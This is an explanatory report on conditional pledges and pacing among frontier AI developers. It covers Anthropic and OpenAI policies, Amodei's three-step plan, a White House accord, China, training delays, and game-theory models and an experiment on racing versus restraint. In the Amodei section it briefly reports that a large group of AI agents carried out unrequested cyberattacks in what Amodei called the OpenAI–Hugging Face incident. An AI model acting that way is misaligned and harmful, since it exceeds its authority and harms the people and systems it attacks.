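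The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic's own plans include keeping logs of all critical development work and having an outsider review its risk reports. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding: a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, but it has adopted "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

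In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI instead said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. This provision works like the release clauses in the naval treaties of the 1930s.

The difference matters most when developers cannot see what their rivals are doing. Under the two clauses, OpenAI stays at the stricter standard until there is evidence that a rival has fallen short, while Anthropic stays at the lower standard until there is evidence that rivals are meeting the stricter one.

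How much Anthropic gave up in February is debatable. Its earlier promise to pause was voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it, as it did. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had promoted this kind of "if-then commitment" argued that the aim had always been to encourage regulation, and that earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses. But a definition of these commitments quoted in the same discussion includes delaying AI development if necessary. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Rivals and the public can rely more on a promise to pause, even a nonbinding one, than on a freedom to pause.

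### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

The clearest conditional pledge is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

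Favaro and Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They want systems that let developers check whether others have really stopped. With such systems, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other leading developers had verifiably done so too.

The pledge therefore applies only if someone builds a way to verify a slowdown and the other developers then verifiably slow down. The phrase "we expect that we would" is also weaker than a promise, and Anthropic set no penalty for itself if it did not follow through.

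The essay does not say how many developers have to join. It says a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries, which could mean three or ten. The pledge refers to "other developers at or near the frontier", which sounds like all of them. If it means all, any one developer can release Anthropic from the pledge by continuing development. A participation threshold would settle the number, as it does in most environmental treaties. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a credible pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides disputes, but they do not propose any.

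Verification may be the harder condition to meet. Favaro and Clark write that training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the computers involved have many other uses. A developer that carried on in secret while others paused could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a precedent, but note that such inspection systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow down.

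### A request from employees

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of them promised to slow down. The reason given in the statement is that each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone.

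One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. It probably did, because a researcher at one company could now see that senior people at rival companies shared the worry, and could know that they had seen the same list. But signing a request requires little of the signer, and someone could sign in the hope that only rivals would slow down. The list shows that many employees wanted a way to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of whether their companies would use one.

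Researchers could also make a conditional pledge themselves, promising to stop working on new capabilities once enough colleagues at rival labs had made the same promise. If the pledge counted only total signatures, the lab with the most worried staff could fall behind. Suppose that four labs have 500 researchers each, and that the pledge takes effect at 800 signatures. If 450 of those came from one lab, 90 per cent of its researchers would stop working on capabilities, compared with an average of less than a quarter at the other labs. Requiring 200 signatures from each lab would avoid this, but it would let the staff of any one lab block the pledge by not signing.

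Such a pledge would face other obstacles. People who signed early could lose their jobs before it took effect, unless someone they trusted kept the names secret until enough people had signed. Researchers who own shares in their employer would also be giving up money. The companies might replace the researchers who signed, partly with AI. According to Favaro and Clark, Claude still lags well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue, so experienced researchers would be hard to replace today. That advantage may not last, since they also report that AI is getting better at this kind of judgement.

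### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a large group of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if companies used it for safety research.

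His plan has three steps, and each requires more parties to agree than the one before.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
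3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step could make a later conditional pledge easier to keep, because a company that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have. The step itself doesn't slow anything down. Since evaluators are useful to the public even if only one company admits them, Anthropic did not need to wait for the others.

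OpenAI's Altman soon wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also said OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expressed support too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

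Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would reduce the danger of misuse but would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

These replies show that one company's unconditional step can bring a matching one from its main rival, but they did not commit anyone to the second step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman had made a specific promise about evaluators but had agreed only in general terms about speed.

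### The White House accord

US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. On 29 September he invited technology executives to the White House to sign a different kind of agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Six executives signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

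Under the one-page accord, each company should have four layers of control. It should monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. These measures do not depend on rivals adopting them, and none requires a company to slow down.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the government's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty set in advance. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both claim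 to comply while doing very different things.

The accord may still help with verification. It extends the idea of outside evaluators to companies that had not promised them, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If they agree on a shared way to test models, developers will find it easier to write conditions that others can check. But the government's position leaves Amodei's second step in doubt, because he had said parts of it needed government support.

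### China

Anthropic's June pledge depends on developers in several countries stopping, and in practice those countries have to include China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies paused for a year on their own, they could lose that lead.

A joint slowdown looks less attractive from the Chinese side because the American lead would remain if both countries slowed down equally. Amodei presents this as an advantage of his plan. He also supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers would be accepting a slower pace while their rivals tried to keep them behind. Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed his proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

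Chinese developers have accepted some unconditional commitments. Zhipu AI, based in Beijing, was among the 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below certain limits. But each company was to set its own limits, so the promise gives rivals little assurance about when a company would stop.

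The two governments have taken a smaller step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) welcomed a White House plan for a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could give each side some evidence that the other was worried about the same dangers, which a conditional agreement would need, though it would not slow either side down.

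### Two companies that did not wait

Both leading American developers slowed some of their work in the autumn of 2026 without requiring their rivals to do the same. In a statement on superintelligence at the end of November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

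OpenAI said that its pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how large that cost was or how long the pause lasted. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

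UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the true loss is probably lower, because smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the time. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. That could slow its progress for longer than the delay itself.

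Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the delay caused.

One question in the same commentary is how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January.

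Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. On 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a legal filing that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably rescheduled something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public.

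Outside evaluators could provide better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with them, and had earlier let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Evaluators with this access could confirm when a training run began, but they only get it if the company invites them.

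OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. The two delays show why this is a problem. Suppose two equal rivals each stop for six weeks. If they stop at different times, the first falls six weeks behind and catches up only when the second stops, and it may lose customers in the meantime. If they stop together, neither falls behind. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have had the same time for safety work, with less risk of falling behind or losing customers, if they had agreed on when to take it.

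OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed certain levels of capability. It also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither company's promise depends on what rivals do, but each would judge for itself whether it had to stop.

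### Are the conditional pledges sincere?

The commentary in Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose five other developers have to join, and four each have an 80 per cent chance of joining while the fifth has a 5 per cent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is about 2 per cent.

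Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, similarly accused Anthropic of not wanting a pause and of promoting itself before selling shares to the public, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, complained that Anthropic warned about the end of humanity and then raced ahead anyway.

Anthropic answers the first objection in the June essay. Favaro and Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. If the new leaders were less careful, the world might be no safer. This is a good argument against a long pause by one developer with several rivals close behind. It would be much weaker for a developer with a large lead, which could use some of that lead for safety work and still be in front.

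The argument also depends on a company losing most of its influence when it loses the lead. Amodei's November essay gives some reason to doubt this. He describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit staff and its rivals then copy those practices. He adds in a footnote that this works to some extent even for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and argues that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also pushes the others to go faster. If a company in second place can still influence the rest, it loses less by falling behind than the June essay suggests.

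The charge of commercial motive is harder to settle, because safety and profit can both explain the same behaviour. Anthropic benefited from the attention and kept selling new products. It released one major model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. But according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

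Whether a company has helped its rivals meet the condition is a better test of its pledge than its motive. Anthropic has done so in part. After June it let in outside evaluators, called for laws that would apply to every frontier developer and delayed a training run. Those steps make it harder to believe that the June pledge was only publicity. The political economist Andrew Hall, quoted in Outlook Business, thought the proposal had become less far-fetched than it would once have seemed because Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had moved towards stronger reviews of new models.

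But Anthropic has not named the developers whose participation it requires, or said whether it would slow down if all but one of them did. Until it specifies these terms, its rivals cannot know what they would get in return for slowing down, and Anthropic can always justify continuing by citing a developer that has not slowed down.

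## When rival AI developers would restrain each other: models and an experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but a large enough AI disaster could put both out of business. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to slow down, and may also have a selfish reason to slow down itself. In 2026 economists published several mathematical models of when that reason would be strong enough to matter, and two other researchers published an experiment in which people raced each other for money. The models show what a conditional pledge between rivals depends on, but they cannot predict what a particular company will do, because their numbers are mostly illustrative.

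### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. Disaster can strike at any moment when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, but not otherwise. The hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays the same or rises as that firm's capability moves further above the threshold.

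A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Even during a pause, models already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

Until disaster strikes, a firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with time measured in arbitrary units.

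The model has two main patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- The firm in front does whatever pays best against a rival that is catching up. It may slow down and wait, or race on.
- Firms that are level race until they reach the threshold, then advance at the same speed as safety research. If they are slightly above the threshold they pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it they race.

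### When level firms would rather pace

Suppose both firms stand exactly at the threshold. If they pace, each advances at speed g and faces no danger. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so for every 1 of current profit, the whole future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but disaster may end them. The hazard can rise as the firms pull away from the threshold, which makes it awkward to compare with a single number. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, λ_eff, as the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is with the real, changing hazard. Racing is then worth

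1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff) = 1/(2 + λ_eff).

At an effective hazard of 0.9 this comes to 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. At 0.4 it comes to 0.417, and both would rather race. In general, pacing is at least as good when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ_eff, which simplifies to

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth they give up, which is 0.5 in the example.

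### Why a shared preference may not be enough

The inequality shows what the two firms would choose jointly. But each firm chooses alone, so Fudenberg and Koh also work out when each profile is an equilibrium. They find two cutoffs, and only the lower one matches the inequality.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. A firm at the threshold can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing, since a slower rival only raises its payoff. Nobody can hold such a firm to pacing if racing is worth more, but the pacing profile is an equilibrium if pacing is worth at least as much.

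The upper cutoff comes from a different case, in which a leader faces a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader keeps to the threshold, its own progress adds gα to its profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts β. Keeping to the threshold would be worth 1/(r + β − gα) = 1/3 ≈ 0.333 if it could go on forever. Racing is worth 0.345 when the effective hazard, λ_eff, is 0.9, so the leader races. Slowing down alone is better for the leader only when λ_eff is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example.

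| Effective hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The middle region resembles an assurance game. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, and a leader stands at the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.345. If it slows down and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the leader gets 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up.

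The leader gives up its lead in this arrangement, whereas Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead over China.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 would then rule out the racing profile, although at g = 0.5 it is too low even to support pacing. Greater danger also makes restraint easier, since the firms themselves would lose from a disaster.

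However, firms can lose the incentive to pause once they are too far above the threshold. If the hazard were 0.9 everywhere above it, firms level with each other would pause only if they were less than about 0.06 above it. Two racing firms cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time. Beyond that point, both would rather keep racing, because a pause would mean a long wait with no growth and continuing danger.

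### The threat to start racing again

No contract binds the firms to pacing in this model. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple rule can keep them pacing: each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and if either speeds up, both race for ever. This rule is a conditional commitment to pace, and the prospect of a new race makes it binding, as the forfeit did in the locust example.

Suppose one firm breaks the rule at an effective hazard of 0.9. Its rival sees this at once and races too, so the first firm gains no lead and its future is worth 0.345 instead of 0.4. The rival's threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a racing firm at that level of danger. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, level firms at the threshold can keep pacing permanently if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

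The release clauses in the naval treaties of the 1930s used a similar threat, which grew weaker as the treaties neared expiry. In the model, the firms' competition has no final year, but a real AI race might have one if a company expected its next AI system to put it permanently ahead.

The threat can keep firms pacing, but it does not make them start. In the middle region, two firms that expect each other to race will still race. A public pledge may help there, as in other assurance games, even if nobody can enforce it.

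### What hidden progress does to the threat

AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up then has a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival can respond. By racing too, the rival can stop the lead from growing but cannot close it.

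With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, secretly racing is worth about 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), where L is the delay before a rival detects it. With no delay this is 0.345, as before. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at a delay of about 0.61, and with any longer delay a firm does better by cheating. At a hazard of 0.6 the longest delay that still supports pacing is only 0.09, so firms need to detect a race sooner when it is less dangerous.

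Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however open firms are, and above the upper one, firms can keep pacing however long the delay. Hidden progress therefore matters most between the cutoffs, where conditional restraint can also help most. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to evaluators working inside the company. One weakness of this version is its assumption that an AI model poses no danger until its release, whereas Amodei worries about companies using unreleased models to build more powerful ones.

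Firms may also be slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had earlier studied this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms can stop but never restart, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is shorter, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, because the firm that stops first lets its rival pull further ahead.

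Their results also depend on trust. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be a fanatic that will never stop, both race until disaster, even if neither is a fanatic. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Only much faster detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if others "verifiably" do so invites this kind of waiting, unless the companies agree to stop on the same day.

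### A pause between two governments

Governments would face the same difficulty with higher stakes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how quickly two countries would have to detect cheating for a joint pause to survive. In the model, one country is six months ahead. Each can pause its work on new capabilities or advance, and both continue safety research. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

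| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs follow from assuming that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of the world at 4, and that the two share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0.

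Now suppose the two countries pay for inspections. If inspectors discover secret work in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would bring only 0.6. If the discovery comes too late, the cheat gets 3.2. If the chance of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. This is no more than the 2.5 from compliance if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

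Inspections must also be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan assumes that they cost each country 27m, where m is the average number of times a month inspectors would detect a secret programme. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a detection rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme. An agreement can work only if such a programme takes at least that long to change the balance between the two countries.

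### Why the time to respond shrinks

At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, although it is only six months behind. Gan attributes this to the follower's reliance on ideas that spread from the leader, which account for about four-fifths of its initial progress. These ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the rest of it with its own research.

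But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months in the example. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability with many more chips, so it catches up faster. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after inspection costs |
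|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would leave both countries with a payoff below the 1.0 they get from an open race, so they would refuse it. Gan's pause is meant to last 36 months. The AI Futures Project plan that Gan uses as a test case has the United States and China pausing for five years.

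The agreement's end date depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would make the agreement end earlier, in month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up from the start, and inspections at the original price are too expensive from the first day. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable.

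Governments in this model are deterred from cheating because it would leave them worse off on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Lowering that chance to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. Each country would lose about 5.2 as a result, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

Gan also assumes that the follower wins strategic control just by overtaking a paused leader. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The follower's brief lead would have to be very useful, perhaps for a cyberattack, to justify the payoffs in the table.

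Greater danger can weaken this agreement. The 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race is half the 80 per cent in Gan's main simulation. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of inspection deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Great danger has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, because the leader slows down for its own sake and needs no threat.

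### An experiment with a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people trade off speed against safety in a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them by 1.5.

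Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level shared the prize.

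The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. Players saw each other's moves after every round but could not make promises.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90 per cent. In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. Its share of South African participants was also twice that of the other two groups combined, and the difference in play was not significant once the analysis controlled for such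 differences between the groups. A test of each player's general taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move as after a safe one. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In their planned regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still, because the effect appears in only some versions of the analysis.

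### When both safe and unsafe play are stable

To see what kind of game the participants were in, suppose each player must choose one policy for the whole race, always safe or always unsafe. The average race has nine rounds. Two safe players then get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If the maximum risk is p, an unsafe player gets 121.6(1 − p) against a safe opponent and 68(1 − p) against an unsafe one.

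If the other player plays safe, playing safe is a best reply when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), so p must be about 0.52 or more. If the other player plays unsafe, playing unsafe is a best reply when 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p must be about 0.92 or less. Between these two values, mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both stable, and the race is an assurance game. One player's payoffs at a maximum risk of 60 per cent are as follows.

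| | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Much as in the locust example, a player should choose safety here if the chance that the opponent will do the same is at least 68 per cent. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a chance of 3 per cent would be enough. The 90 per cent group did not play far more safely than the 60 per cent group, as it should have if people had reasoned this way.

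One reason may be that players could change their minds after every round. Someone facing an opponent who always plays safe can make a single unsafe move, copy the opponent from then on, and win by half a step. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing safe is no longer stable in any of the three treatments.

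At maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies in this larger game lead to unsafe play in every round. At 90 per cent, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent, so both players stay safe throughout. Restraint survives because it is conditional. But the strategy is strong partly because a player who copies an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind, loses the race and so escapes the setback, which real AI developers could not count on.

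*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The language models followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

| | Rivals | What they can see | Beliefs about the danger | Whom a disaster harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model | Two firms | Everything at once, or after a fixed delay | Both know the hazard | Both firms |
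| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping model | Two firms | A rival's stop, at once or after a random delay | Both know the hazard | Both firms |
| Gan | Two governments | Secret work, if inspectors find it | Both use the same probabilities | Both countries |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Two people | Every past move | Both know the exact risk | Only the winner |

All four have two rivals, while the real race has at least five American companies and several Chinese ones. The stopping model partly extends to more rivals. If every stop is visible immediately, any number of firms will stop by the same point as two would, because each knows that the rest will see it stop and follow. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also by Gan, finds that with more companies in the race, each requires a larger reduction in danger before it will accept another month of delay. One company's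 restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only part of the way. If ten firms followed the rule of racing after any departure, a single careless firm could end the restraint of the other nine.

The assumption that rivals agree about the danger may be the least realistic. Suppose that, of two level firms in the pacing example, one thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. The second expects 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The first would have liked to pace, but at 0.9 its best reply to a racing rival is to race. Perfect monitoring would not help them, because neither is hiding anything, but evidence that persuaded the second firm of the danger would help.

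*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the perceived danger of AI affects whether two states race or pause. The result depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be, how far apart they are in the race and how much the winner would gain. There are four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, which would make a joint pause more likely. However, their model uses a single estimate of the danger for both states, so it does not cover a case in which only Washington or only Beijing becomes worried.

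Whether firms restrain themselves also depends on how much of the harm falls on them. In the pacing model, they do so only because a disaster would end their own profits. Suppose the effective hazard of disaster is 0.9, but only half of disasters would ruin the firms, while the rest would harm the public and leave the firms in business. The firms then face a hazard of 0.45, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so they race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also took losses to society into account.

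## How agreed triggers could work among AI developers

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real AI developers don't, so they would have to agree on a trigger, such as a test result, for stopping or slowing down. They would also have to settle what work must stop, who must stop it, who judges the result, how to check compliance, and when work can resume.

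The fullest design comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

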